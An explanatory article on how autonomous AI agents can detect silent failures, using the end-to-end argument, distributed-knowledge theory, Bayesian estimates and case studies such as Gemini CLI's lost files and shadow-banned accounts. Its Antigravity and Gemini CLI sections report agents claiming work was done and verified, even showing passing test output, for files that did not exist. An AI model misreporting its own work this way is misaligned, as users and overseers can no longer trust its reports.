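# How autonomous agents detect silent failures in their environment

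## How an agent learns what its actions did, and how that can fail unnoticed

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using other software. The model only reads and writes text, so to move a file or pay a bill, it writes a request, called a tool call, to a program such as a database, a command line or a company's web service. Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, runs the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing its next step. A feedback channel is any route by which information about an action gets back to the agent. Return values and error messages are the obvious examples, but replies from people, account balances and page-view counts are feedback channels too.

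*ProbeAgent* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing agents' mistakes, writes an agent's run as a sequence *o*₀, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂ and so on, where each *a* is an action and each *o* an observation. The sequence does not include the state of the world. When the agent chooses its third action, it has its instructions, its training, its two previous actions and three observations. If its actions have stopped working but the observations look the same as before, nothing in the sequence gives it a reason to act differently.

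An agent might send a small firm's invoices through Stripe, a payments company. For each customer it makes a "send" call and, according to Stripe's *Send an invoice for manual payment*, gets back the invoice as a data record with dozens of fields, including the customer's address, the total and the due date. The agent records the invoice as sent and moves on to the next customer. If the agent was given a key for Stripe's test mode, where developers try out their code, the call still returns the invoice record and the system even generates an "invoice.sent" event, but no email goes out. In the documentation's sample reply, which comes from test mode, the plainest sign is that the "livemode" field is "false". The sample invoice is due seven days after it is created, so on similar terms a missing payment would look normal for at least a week.

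### Where the effect gets lost

A wrong key spoils the request at the very start. The effect can also vanish further along, after the agent already has its "accepted":

1. The request goes to the wrong system, as with the test key, or the right system ignores part of it.
2. The job waits in a queue. Many services answer at once and do the work later, and HTTP, the protocol that web services speak, has a status code for this, 202 Accepted. The HTTP standard from the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical specifications, describes that code as "intentionally noncommittal". The server may still refuse the job when its turn comes, and HTTP has no way of sending a second status code to correct the first.
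3. Execution fails. The program that does the work crashes halfway, or writes its output somewhere nobody looks.
4. Delivery fails. The invoice leaves the sender's system and a mail server on the way drops it.
5. The result exists but other people cannot see it. The invoice lands in a spam folder; a post shows up on its author's screen and on no one else's.

In all five, the reply can be accurate. It acknowledges that some system received or accepted a request, but that does not show that the effect occurred. As a class, HTTP's success codes mean only that the server received, understood and accepted the request. The code 200 OK also means that the request succeeded, but even a correct 200 describes only what the server had done when it answered, not what happens to an email an hour later.

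An error message, like a success message, doesn't establish what an action did. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with actions that take effect even though the agent receives an error, a timeout or an out-of-date reading. If the action was sending an invoice, an agent that retries sends the customer a second one. The paper's remedy is a small piece of code that checks, before any retry, whether the intended outcome already exists.

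### Loud and silent failures

A silent failure gives the agent no error signal, unlike a loud failure, which produces an error, a refusal or a timeout. The agent either gets a result that looks normal or gets nothing back in a situation where that is common.

Researchers often use the term more narrowly. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, call a failure silent when the tool call appears to succeed, the information it returns is insufficient for the task, and nobody tells the user or agent about the gap. They audited 15 scientific tools, mostly biological databases, and confirmed 91 such failures by hand. Of these, 52 arose in the API, which programs use to query the database, and 25 in the wrapper, the code that adapts the API for an agent. Most of the information was therefore lost before it reached the model. The agent in the audit generally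 told the user about loud failures, such as an unavailable service, but often failed to mention silent ones. Singh and colleagues built their tests around faults they already suspected, so the counts help show where such faults occur but are a poor measure of how common they are.

That definition presupposes that something comes back. Agents that send emails and publish posts need a wider one, which takes in three situations:

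- The reply looks normal and the action had no effect, as with the test-mode invoice.
- The reply looks normal and its content is wrong, incomplete or old. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports on "the records".
- No reply comes, and silence is also what a working channel often produces. An agent writes to forty prospective customers and hears nothing. Perhaps none of them is interested. Perhaps none of the emails left the building.

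These three cases call for different checks. When an action may have had no effect, the natural check is a read-back, in which the agent looks up the state of the world afterwards by a route other than the action's own reply. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gives the rule for data that an agent writes to a service as "a read returns the write".

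A second query may not expose wrong content, since the same database may well return the same 1,000 records. The agent needs to compare the content with another source or with something it knows independently. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of silent tool errors, gives the example of a person who multiplies 120 by 131 on a calculator. That person expects the result to end in zero, and can spot some wrong answers without knowing the right one.

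When an agent gets no response, it can use a probe, an action taken only to test the channel, whose correct result the agent knows in advance. (*ProbeAgent* uses the same word for a test of the agent itself.) The agent with forty unanswered emails could send one to an address it controls. If that copy never arrives, the customers' silence is very little evidence about their interest. If it does arrive, the channel works at least as far as that mailbox, which is some evidence, but not proof, that the other forty were delivered. When a job is supposed to report at fixed times, a missing report is a sign of a possible failure even without a probe.

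Checks can also raise false alarms, reporting a fault where there is none. If an agent writes to a database and reads the record back one second later, the read may reach a copy that does not have the new data yet. An agent that trusts this reading will do the job twice or abandon work that was going well. More suspicion is therefore not always better, and a method that catches every silent failure by doubting everything would be useless in practice.

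Sun and colleagues separate three steps in dealing with a faulty tool: noticing that something is wrong, identifying which component caused it, and choosing how to recover. A good error message can give the agent most of the information it needs for all three. Without one, the agent has trouble even noticing the fault and has to rely on indirect cues, such as two tools that contradict each other or one tool that returns different results for the same query.

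### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers ran into this problem decades before there were AI agents. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) is the classic treatment, and its main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B.

The copy takes five steps. A program on A reads the file from disk. It passes the file to the communication system, which splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B. Software on B unpacks them and hands the data to B's half of the copying program. That program writes the file to B's disk. Errors can occur at nearly every point. A's disk may return bad data, buggy software may garble the file while copying it between areas of memory, the memory or processor may glitch, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either machine may crash partway through.

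Saltzer and colleagues recommend checking the copy at the end rather than trying to make every step reliable. Making every step reliable would require correct programs throughout, many of them written by other people, and brute-force measures such as doing everything three times seem wasteful when faults are rare. For the final check, the file is stored with a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from its contents and that will almost certainly differ if the contents change. After the transfer, B reads the file back from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A, which compares it with the original. The program counts the copy as done only if the two match; otherwise it may start again.

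Even a perfectly reliable network would remove only one threat from the list, so the program would still need its final check. With that check in place, the better network only reduces the number of retries. This is the end-to-end argument, which holds that only a check at the place where the job is supposed to end can establish that the job was done.

Without a check at the final destination, data can be corrupted unnoticed, as happened at M.I.T. Gateways joined several local networks there, and the system verified a checksum on each hop between gateways. Programmers knew about the checksums and assumed transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was stored in a gateway, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. An operating system's source files passed through that gateway repeatedly, and some were corrupted.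 Their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

Saltzer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a packet to the sender whenever it delivered a message to a host computer. This was of little help to applications because it didn't show whether the host had acted on the message. Only the program receiving the message could report whether it had acted on it. An agent that receives "accepted" from a web service has much the same problem.

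In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues describe partial faults in very large cloud systems that failure detectors may miss even as the applications that depend on those systems suffer. They call this differential observability. For example, a health monitor inside the mail service can report that email is working while a customer is still waiting for an invoice, and the customer's observation is the one that matters to the firm.

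The argument needs some adjustment before it applies to agents. Saltzer and colleagues call it a guideline, "not an absolute rule", and warn that identifying the ends takes care. If the agent's task is to get an invoice to a customer, the end is the customer's mailbox, but if the task is to get the firm paid, the end is the firm's bank account, and even a perfect check of the email isn't enough. Agents also face a practical difficulty that the file-copying program doesn't. That program runs on both machines, whereas an agent has nothing running in the customer's mailbox. Often it can't inspect every step up to the end, so the last stretch stays unverified.

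### When a working world and a broken one look the same

A clever agent can sometimes work out that something is wrong without such checks, but its own history limits what it can know. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines this limit precisely for processors in a network. Each processor has a view, which can depend only on its history: its initial state, the messages it has sent and received, and the times on its clock if it has one. Two situations are indistinguishable to the processor if its view is the same in both. It knows a fact exactly when that fact holds in every situation it cannot distinguish from the present one. In symbols, processor *i* knows φ at time *t* of run *r* if φ is true at every (*r*′, *t*′) for which *v*(*i*, *r*′, *t*′) = *v*(*i*, *r*, *t*), where *v* is the view.

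Under this definition, the agent does not know that the invoice reached the customer. Everything the agent has seen is consistent both with her having the email and with a spam filter having caught it, because Stripe's reply is identical in either case. Thinking more about the reply won't help, since the agent's reasoning would also be identical.

Control engineers have an equivalent result. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) shows that a monitor cannot detect an attacker's interference with a computer-controlled physical system if the system, running normally from some other starting state, would have produced the same output: *y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are starting states, *u* is the interference and 0 stands for its absence. This follows because the monitor is deterministic, so the same output gives the same verdict.

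The test-mode invoice is an easier case than the spam filter because the agent received something that differs between the two worlds, the "livemode" field, and a more attentive agent would notice it. With the spam filter, everything the agent received is the same in both worlds, so it needs a new observation that would differ between them, for instance by having someone telephone the customer. Whether an agent detects a failure often depends less on its intelligence than on whether it has already received evidence of the failure.

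Knowledge here means certainty. Without it, an agent can still treat one world as more likely than the other, and one can calculate how far silence should shift the odds, as the case of the invisible account below illustrates. But an agent that cannot tell the worlds apart does not know that anything is broken, either. Sometimes it should abstain, meaning it should report that it cannot determine the answer.

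Most agents only need to learn that a job is done, and one truthful reply from the place where the job ends is enough for that. The problem is harder when each side will act only if it is certain that the other will too. Halpern and Moses also analyse this case, using a puzzle in which two generals must attack together or lose, and can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. One proposes dawn, the other acknowledges, and the first acknowledges the acknowledgement. No finite number of messages is enough, because whoever sent the last one cannot be sure it arrived.

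### The choice of cases

The nine cases below differ mainly in which observation distinguished failure from success and who could make it. Three concern actions out in the world. The first is Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, which lost a user's files in 2025. It is the simplest case because the evidence was on the same disk. An account whose posts nobody else can see is much harder, since the posts look normal to their author and an absence of replies proves little. Emails, orders and payments that stall after acceptance involve money, other people and long delays.

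Incidents rarely come with a complete record, so the next three cases are controlled studies in which the researchers know the right answer. One group uses fault injection, which means deliberately breaking a tool to see how an agent responds. The RetryRealistic experiment adds truncated data and the outcome of fabrication, in which the agent states a specific, unsupported answer as fact. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) explains that fabrication is worse than an honest "the data is unavailable" because people who later rely on the agent's output can recover from the honest answer. The SilentGuard study looks at APIs that ignore part of a request, and it uses the harness to detect these failures.

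One of the remaining cases covers agents that report success when their records show none, which hides the failure from the user. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) notes that the record of what an agent did is its log of tool calls, not the prose around it. Another case covers sub-agents and scheduled jobs that stop without an error, where the fault is inside the agent's own machinery. The last case is the only full false alarm in the set, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly decided that its computer had been sabotaged.

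## Files lost in a folder that was never created: Gemini CLI, 2025

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, was trying out coding agents on a Windows computer. He asked Gemini CLI to rename its working folder and move the files inside it to "anuraag_xyz project". At the end of the session, the agent told him that it had lost his data. The press reported that an AI had destroyed a user's files, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which dates the event to 21 July, still describes them as permanently deleted.

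The files apparently weren't lost. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, one commenter quotes a later post by Gupta on his own bug report, GitHub issue 4586. Gupta writes there that he found the files in the root of his C: drive. If so, the agent was wrong both when it reported success without checking and when it reported a permanent loss with no way of looking for the files.

### The commands

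The session, as far as the published accounts allow one to reconstruct it, went like this:

1. The agent found that it couldn't rename the folder it was running in, and proposed making a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The command `mkdir` creates a folder and `..` means "one level up", so the new folder should have appeared on the desktop, beside the old one.
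3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file. The files left the old folder. The subfolders stayed, because `move *` takes only files, and the agent went on to move them individually.
4. It told Gupta that the job was done. He looked on the desktop, in the file manager and at the exact path, according to LatestLY's *Gemini AI Deleted Users' Files and Apologised Later; Here's What Happened*, and found no such folder.
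5. He asked it to undo the move. It searched, found nothing, and wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location".

### The overwriting theory

Gupta's write-up built its explanation on the agent's guess about `mkdir`, and WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) and others repeated that explanation. On Windows, `move` puts a file into the destination if that is an existing folder, but renames the file to the destination's name if nothing by that name exists.

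Suppose the old folder holds notes.txt, plan.txt and app.py, and `mkdir ..\new` has failed. The agent moves the files one at a time, and Windows overwrites existing files without a confirmation prompt.

| Command | Left in the old folder | "new" on the desktop |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir ..\new` (fails) | notes.txt, plan.txt, app.py | does not exist |
| `move notes.txt ..\new` | plan.txt, app.py | a file with the contents of notes.txt |
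| `move plan.txt ..\new` | app.py | a file with the contents of plan.txt |
| `move app.py ..\new` | nothing | a file with the contents of app.py |

Two of the three files no longer exist, and the third has lost its name and extension. Each `move` succeeded, so the agent would not have received an error.

This probably isn't what happened to Gupta, though the hazard is real. The agent moved his files with a single `move *`, and commenters in the frontpage thread point out that on Windows this command fails when the destination is missing, with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", and nothing is lost. (One commenter maintained that Windows would create the folder instead, which wouldn't destroy anything either.) When files are moved one at a time, Windows normally prompts before overwriting, but not when the command comes from a batch file, as an agent's commands might.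 Even then, an item named "anuraag_xyz project" should have been left on the desktop, and one commenter who looked for it in the command output didn't find it.

Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had produced his explanation with AI help. In the later post he said that Gemini CLI's replies, and then the analysis by Gemini and Claude, had sent him down "a bad rabbit hole". The only evidence that the files survived is one commenter's quotation, but their survival would explain why there was no leftover file on the desktop, which the overwriting theory can't explain.

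### How files could end up in C:\

`mkdir` normally prints an error when it fails, but nobody in the thread points to one in the session. One commenter took the absence of an error as a sign that the command had created the folder somewhere unexpected. He suggested that the agent's shell (the program that runs typed commands) might have reached the project through a link stored elsewhere on the disk, in which case `..` could lead to the folder that contains the link rather than to the desktop. Another commenter wondered whether the agent's security restrictions had blocked `mkdir` because the new folder lay outside the project, but that alone wouldn't explain files in C:\.

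Faulty quotation marks are another possible cause. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a user of Cursor, another coding tool, reports that an agent tried to delete one temporary folder but began wiping the whole D: drive, with about 210,000 deletions in some forty seconds. The user says a backslash before a quotation mark changed how Windows read the command. A stray backslash at the start of Gupta's path would have had a similar effect, because Windows reads such a path from the root of the drive. That fits where he found the files, but it is still conjecture, and a bug in a different tool is weak evidence about Gemini CLI.

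### Which checks would have worked

WinBuzzer, following Gupta, attributes the failure to a missing "read-after-write" check. That is right, but some obvious checks would have passed while the files were going to the wrong place.

The easiest check is the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, with 0 meaning success. Google's *Gemini CLI Deep-Dive* says the tool captures the exit code along with everything a command prints, at least when it runs commands in bash, the usual shell on Linux. If `mkdir` failed, its exit code should have been nonzero. The agent only had to check whether the code was 0, although Gupta's write-up suggested that the many possible error codes might have confused it. If `mkdir` instead made the folder in C:\, it correctly returned 0.

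An exit code of 0 can mislead in other ways too. *CLI*, a bug report on the note-taking program Obsidian, describes a command that moves a note into a newly created folder. The command prints "Moved:" and exits with 0, but the note disappears from Obsidian's file list and search until the user reloads the program.

Testing whether the folder exists is better, as long as the agent doesn't reuse the path it has just used. If the shell resolved `..\anuraag_xyz project` to a folder in C:\ when creating it, a check with the same path would find that folder. The agent had to check another way, for instance by listing the desktop by its full path, starting from C:\Users. That test catches both a folder that was never created and one that was created elsewhere. It takes one command, which the agent can run before moving any files.

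Counting files is useful only at the destination. The old folder ends up empty whether the move succeeded, overwrote files or sent them to C:\, so an agent that checks only there will take every outcome for success. For the three files above, it should expect three items in the new folder with their original names and sizes. If the files had overwritten each other, it would find that "new" isn't a folder, but two files would already be gone. The agent can avoid that risk by copying the files, checking the copies and only then deleting the originals.

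The agent could also have ended the destination with a backslash, which would have made Windows treat it as a folder. When one commenter tried this with a missing folder, Windows reported that it could not find the path and had moved 0 files. The backslash makes the failure visible, but it wouldn't help if the folder existed in the wrong place.

It is unclear whether the agent could have made these checks. The AI Agent Index's *Gemini CLI* describes tools for listing and searching directories, as well as the shell. But the agent wrote that security constraints kept it from searching outside the project folder, even though it had just used a shell command to move files out of it. If it really could write to a place it couldn't read, it couldn't confirm its own work there. It should have asked Gupta to confirm that the new folder was on his desktop before moving anything into it.

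The same restriction weakens the agent's conclusion, in its final message, that the loss was irreversible. The agent had searched the only folder it could see, and finding that folder empty showed only that the files weren't there.

Search tools can also fail silently. A user of Google's tools reports in *[BUG/Windows] grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths (Workaround included)* that an agent's text search finds nothing whenever it receives a file's full path. The agent then concludes that existing code is missing and starts damaging it. *Glob file search returns zero results when target_directory is on another drive* describes a similar fault in Cursor, where one file-finding tool returned nothing for a folder on the D drive, while two other tools could read the files there. An agent can expose this kind of fault by searching in the same way for a file it knows exists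 before it believes "0 results".

### Antigravity: success with no files

Gupta's agent did move files, but in a case reported in May 2026 by a user of Antigravity, Google's coding environment, it isn't clear whether the agent's account of its own tools can be believed. According to *Antigravity bug* (2026), the agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, showed proposed changes to seven files, two of them new, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent then wrote that it had implemented and verified the feature, and displayed test output in which every test passed.

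The user searched the entire machine from a terminal for the two new files and found neither. Git, which records versions of the code, had no trace of them in its history, and its log of recent operations showed that the work had not been saved and then reverted. Apart from background logs, no file in the project had changed in the previous hour. The report is not fully consistent, since it counts none of the claimed changes as present but also includes the agent's remark that the user had confirmed edits to one of the seven files. The two new files, including the tests that had supposedly passed, were certainly missing.

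When the user confronted it, the agent said its file-writing tools had returned "Created file" when they had only prepared a proposal for the user to accept. That may well be true, and it would mean the agent took an acknowledgement as proof that the files had been written. But it doesn't explain why the files were still missing after the user accepted the proposals.

The test results are harder to explain. The agent called them hallucinated, but it also wrote that it couldn't see why its commands had "produced 'successful' output for non-existent files". If the model invented the output, the shell was working, and the log of tool calls would show an error or no test run at all. A later section examines how often agents make false claims of success like this. If the shell tool returned false output, the agent was misled, and running more commands through the same tool wouldn't have helped.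 The agent's explanation can't be used to tell which happened, because the model composed it afterwards, just as Gemini CLI composed "likely failed silently". The raw log could be, but the user doesn't list it among the evidence.

The user's search was convincing because it didn't pass through Antigravity. By its own account, the agent had earlier "discovered" one of the missing components in a directory listing it had made up. A read-back by the agent is therefore only as reliable as the channel it reads through and how faithfully the model represents what it reads.

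The same user had caught two other false reports within five days, also by checking independently. In one, a service that the agent called active was stuck in a restart loop. In the other, three of six items that it had reported as written were empty skeletons. In *[BUG] Persistent Context Broken on Windows*, a second user says the agent claimed to have saved a summary to its knowledge base, but no file appeared in the folder. User reports like these show that the problem occurs, but not how often.

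### Safeguards for file changes

The safeguards that coding tools document mostly limit damage or help undo it. Gemini CLI's checkpointing feature saves a snapshot of the project before the agent changes files. *Google Gemini CLI Cheatsheet* (Schmid) lists it as an option that the user switches on, with a `/restore` command to go back. A copy of the documentation on Glama gives file-writing and file-editing tools as examples of what triggers a snapshot. Gupta's agent used shell commands, so it isn't clear that the feature would have protected him. Even with a snapshot, somebody has to notice that files are missing before they can restore them.

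The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an AI-generated summary, mentions urgent patches from Google. It combines Gupta's case with security flaws that let outsiders run commands and extract data, so it is poor evidence that Google changed how the agent confirms file operations.

In 2026, GPT-5.6 actually deleted users' files unexpectedly while running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, according to Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026). The model would try to redefine the setting that points to the user's home folder, to use it for temporary files, and then delete the real home folder by mistake. Sottiaux found that this happened most often when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox or automatic review of its actions. Those protections can stop a destructive command, but they don't tell an agent whether a harmless command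 has worked.

The Antigravity user asked Google to make "Accept all" return a list of which changes had succeeded and which had failed, and to require the agent to consult it before calling the work complete. This would be closer to a read-back check. The harness would have to compile the list by reading the disk after the write, because a list compiled from the proposed changes would have shown all seven as made.

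## An account whose posts nobody else can see

Anyone who searched the whole of Gupta's disk would have found his files in the same places. But a website can show different people different content, because its server builds each page on request and can often identify who requested it. Some sites use this to hide a user's posts from everyone else without telling the user, a practice known as shadow banning.

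Search Engine Journal's *Reddit Finally Ends Shadowbans, Replaces With Account Suspensions* gives Reddit's definition of a shadow ban, under which a user's posts and profile page are visible only to that user, and only while logged in. An agent therefore can't detect the ban by checking for its post through the same account. The call that submits the post returns success, and the post appears when the agent fetches its list of posts.

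According to The Conversation, the term "shadow banning" first appeared in 2001 for posts that only their author could see, and now also covers demotion, where a platform ranks a post so low that few people see it. Platforms that deny shadow banning usually mean the 2001 sense. An agent can test for full invisibility with a yes-or-no check, but demotion only lowers figures such as view counts. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) therefore uses view counts to look for hidden changes in the visibility of posts on X, formerly Twitter.

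### How common the bans are

The best measurements come from Twitter in 2020 and 2021. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) automatically tested more than 2.5 million profiles for three kinds of ban. *An audit of Twitter’s shadowban sanctions in the United States* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2021) tested for the same three and a milder fourth.

| Restriction | What other people see | Profiles affected in the crawl by Le Merrer and colleagues |
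|---|---|---|
| Search suggestion ban | The account never comes up as a suggestion while they type | 41,071 |
| Search ban | The account never appears in search results, even under its exact name | 23,219 |
| Ghost ban | A notice that the tweet is unavailable stands in its place | 3,681 |
| Reply deboost | The account's replies appear only after a click on "show more replies" | not tested |

Le Merrer and colleagues found at least one of the first three restrictions on 2.34% of accounts in a sample of randomly chosen older accounts and those they interacted with, compared with 0.50% of accounts around members of the French parliament. The tests don't produce false positives, but they can miss kinds of ban that nobody knows how to test for.

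Jaidka and colleagues found restrictions on 6.2% of 41,092 American accounts. The two figures are compatible because theirs counts any account restricted at least once in six rounds of testing. Their poster, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* (Jaidka, Churina and colleagues), dates the rounds from June 2020 to June 2021. The published version, *Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023), covers about 25,000 accounts and calls the bans relatively rare.

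The average across all users is a poor guide to an agent's own risk. In the 2021 analysis, accounts that a bot-detection program rated as more bot-like were more likely to have the first three restrictions, but not the fourth. According to The Conversation, accounts less than two weeks old with fewer than 200 followers are also at higher risk. A new account run by an agent fits both descriptions.

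Le Merrer and colleagues also found that users were nearly four times as likely to be banned if they had a banned neighbour in the network of replies and retweets. In one neighbourhood of 703 accounts, 45% were banned. Twitter had attributed such restrictions to bugs, but a bug that struck accounts at random would have a probability of about 10⁻³¹⁵ of producing that neighbourhood.

### Tenner's empty list

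On 2 September 2026, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier published an email from a sender that called itself Tenner. It described itself as an autonomous instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Its operator had given it a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. It was not allowed to use the operator's identity, forge documents, or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. The email mostly lists what stopped it, including email and payment problems of the kind the next section covers.

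One entry concerns the technology forum Hacker News. The site let Tenner register, and Tenner's profile page loaded with the status code 200, but Tenner wrote that its list of submissions "renders zero rows logged out". Tenner concluded that the site had shadowbanned it.

The logged-out view is a good test because the request no longer identifies the author. While the agent is logged in, each request carries a token that identifies its account, and the server returns the posts whether or not it hides them from others. In Halpern and Moses's terms, the agent's view is the same in both worlds. Without the token, the server returns what it would show a stranger, so the posts appear only if the account isn't hidden. The test takes one more page request, and the agent doesn't have to wait for replies.

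The profile page loaded for Tenner with a code 200, but on Hacker News it evidently can load even when an account's posts are hidden, so the code was no evidence either way. On Reddit it would have been evidence against a shadow ban, because a shadow ban there hides the profile page too. An agent has to know which page on the site it is using changes when an account's posts are hidden.

People have found their own bans in the same way. In hamy.xyz's *Are you shadow-banned from Hacker News?* (2023), a blogger who had worked on fraud controls at Instagram describes opening his list of submissions twice, once logged in and once in a private browser window. The logged-in list ran up to that month, but the public one stopped in October 2020, so nobody else had seen the links he posted for three years. His comments were unaffected, so an agent that checked only comments would have concluded that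 the account was fine.

*Hellbanned from Hacker News* (2012) applies the comparison to speed. The writer suspected a deliberate slowdown because the site took 10 to 20 seconds to respond while he was logged in. When he logged out, it responded at once. It was also fast from another account, which ruled out a general slowdown.

Tenner's evidence is weaker than the blogger's. In the email, Tenner reports the logged-out list but not the logged-in one, and doesn't say how many posts it had submitted, though an account that has never posted also shows zero rows. Elsewhere in the email, Tenner writes that Hacker News refused its server's address "outright", which seems to conflict with having registered there, unless the two remarks describe different attempts.

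Even if the posts existed and were invisible, a ban on the account is only one explanation. In Altman's *Two HN Announcements* (2015), the Hacker News moderator explains that a post becomes "[dead]", and disappears for everyone who hasn't switched on a special setting, when its author is banned, a software filter trips or enough users flag it. According to hamy.xyz, Hacker News can also hide links to a particular website. With only one or two submissions, any of these would have emptied Tenner's list. Tenner could safely report that logged-out readers couldn't see the posts, but not that Hacker News had banned the account.

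A control would have helped to rule out simpler faults. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes automated accounts whose watch history TikTok recorded almost exactly, though most of the accounts were missing their likes and follows. The researchers found the same gap in ordinary accounts used only through the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app registered normally. This suggests that the gap came from using the website rather than from a hidden sanction against bots. For Tenner, the equivalent control is to open an established user's submission list, logged out and from the same server. If that list is empty too, the fault lies in how the agent fetches or reads the page.

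Tenner is the only source for this story. The email links to a public ledger of the run, which Tenner says includes its errors and two corrections, but Tenner also wrote the ledger, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. When a commenter suggested that a person might be pretending to be an AI, Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that the emails read like AI writing, but the test works the same way whether a person or an AI ran it.

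### What sixty unanswered posts are worth

Most people notice that nobody is responding to their posts before they check the logged-out view. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of people who believed they had a shadow ban, in which 44% had diagnosed it from a drop in engagement and 42% had checked from a second account.

An agent can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly a lack of replies suggests that its account is hidden. Suppose the site hides 2% of accounts, close to the rate that Le Merrer and colleagues measured. Suppose also that each post from a visible account has an independent 5% chance of getting a reply, and that posts from a hidden account never get one. The agent has published 60 posts without a reply.

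1. If the account is hidden, the probability of this silence is 1.
2. If the account works, it is 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.
3. The probability that the account is hidden is therefore (0.02 × 1) / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.046) ≈ 0.31.

After 60 unanswered posts, the account is still more likely to be working than hidden, even though fewer than one in twenty working accounts would go that long without a reply. Of 1,000 accounts, 20 are hidden, and none of those get replies. About 45 of the 980 working accounts get no replies either. The agent knows only that its account is one of these 65, so the chance that the account is hidden is 20 in 65, or about 31%.

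Now the agent uses a probe. It arranges for somebody to reply to its next post, and on a working account that person would manage to do so 95% of the time. No reply comes. The starting point is now 0.31 instead of 0.02, and a working account would produce this result with probability 0.05:

0.31 / (0.31 + 0.69 × 0.05) ≈ 0.90

Each ordinary unanswered post multiplies the odds that the account is hidden by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, while an unanswered probe multiplies them by 1/0.05, or 20. It would take about 58 ordinary unanswered posts to move the odds as far as one unanswered probe. An agent that had sent the probe first would have gone from 2% to 29% after one post, and a second failed probe would have taken it to 89% if the two failures were independent. They wouldn't be independent if both probes relied on a reply from the same person, who was on holiday. A reply to a probe shows that the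 account isn't hidden, at least for that post and that reader. The reader should preferably be a stranger, since The Conversation warns that friends and followers may still see posts that are hidden from others.

All of this assumed that the agent knew its reply rate. Usually it doesn't, and its posts may get few replies because they are dull. In the table, the starting point stays at 2% and only the reply rate changes.

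| Chance of a reply to each post | Chance of being hidden after 60 silent posts | After one failed probe as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | over 99% |
| 5% | 31% | 90% |
| 2% | 6% | 58% |
| 1% | 4% | 43% |
| Unknown, 5% on average | 8% | 63% |

In the last row, the reply rate *p* is uncertain, with density 19(1 − *p*)¹⁸. This distribution has a mean of 5% but gives more weight to low rates. Averaged over it, the probability that a working account gets no reply to *n* posts is 19/(19 + *n*). For 60 posts that is 0.24, compared with 0.046 when the rate is known to be 5%, so the silence is much weaker evidence that the posts are hidden.

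Waiting longer doesn't help much either. After 600 silent posts, the chance that the account is hidden is only 40%, whereas it would be almost 100% if the response rate were known to be 5%. Silence could mean that the account is hidden or that its posts are dull, and much of the evidence from each further silent post supports the second explanation. The probe avoids this problem because the person who promised to reply will do so however dull the post is.

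An agent can also track visits to the links it posts, since visits are more frequent than replies. In Aha!'s *How I Was Unbanned from Hacker News*, the writer noticed that a link posted there had brought almost no visitors, though such links normally bring at least a few. If nine in ten working posts attract a visitor, getting no visits makes the odds that a post is hidden 10 times higher. The writer then asked a colleague to look for the post, and the colleague couldn't see it.

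The 2% starting probability is the least certain number in the calculation. Most of the restrictions that Le Merrer and colleagues counted affect only search and suggestions, so people can still reply to the account. The ghost ban is closest to full invisibility, and it affected roughly one profile in 700. If the calculation starts from that rate and assumes a 5% reply rate, 60 posts without a reply raise the probability of invisibility to 3%, and the failed probe then raises it to 38%. For a new, automated account on a site that is hostile to bots, 20% might be a fairer starting probability, and the 60 posts alone would then raise it to 84%. None of these figures was measured on Hacker News. An agent that can open the logged-out page should do that before estimating probabilities.

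Human experience suggests that treating silence alone as a sign of a ban produces many false alarms. Reddit has a forum, r/ShadowBan, where users can check whether they are banned. Its settings automatically approve posts by banned users, so a program can see each post and reply with the account's status. This is a better test than the promised reply, because the program should answer whether or not the account is banned. If no answer comes, the program is probably at fault.

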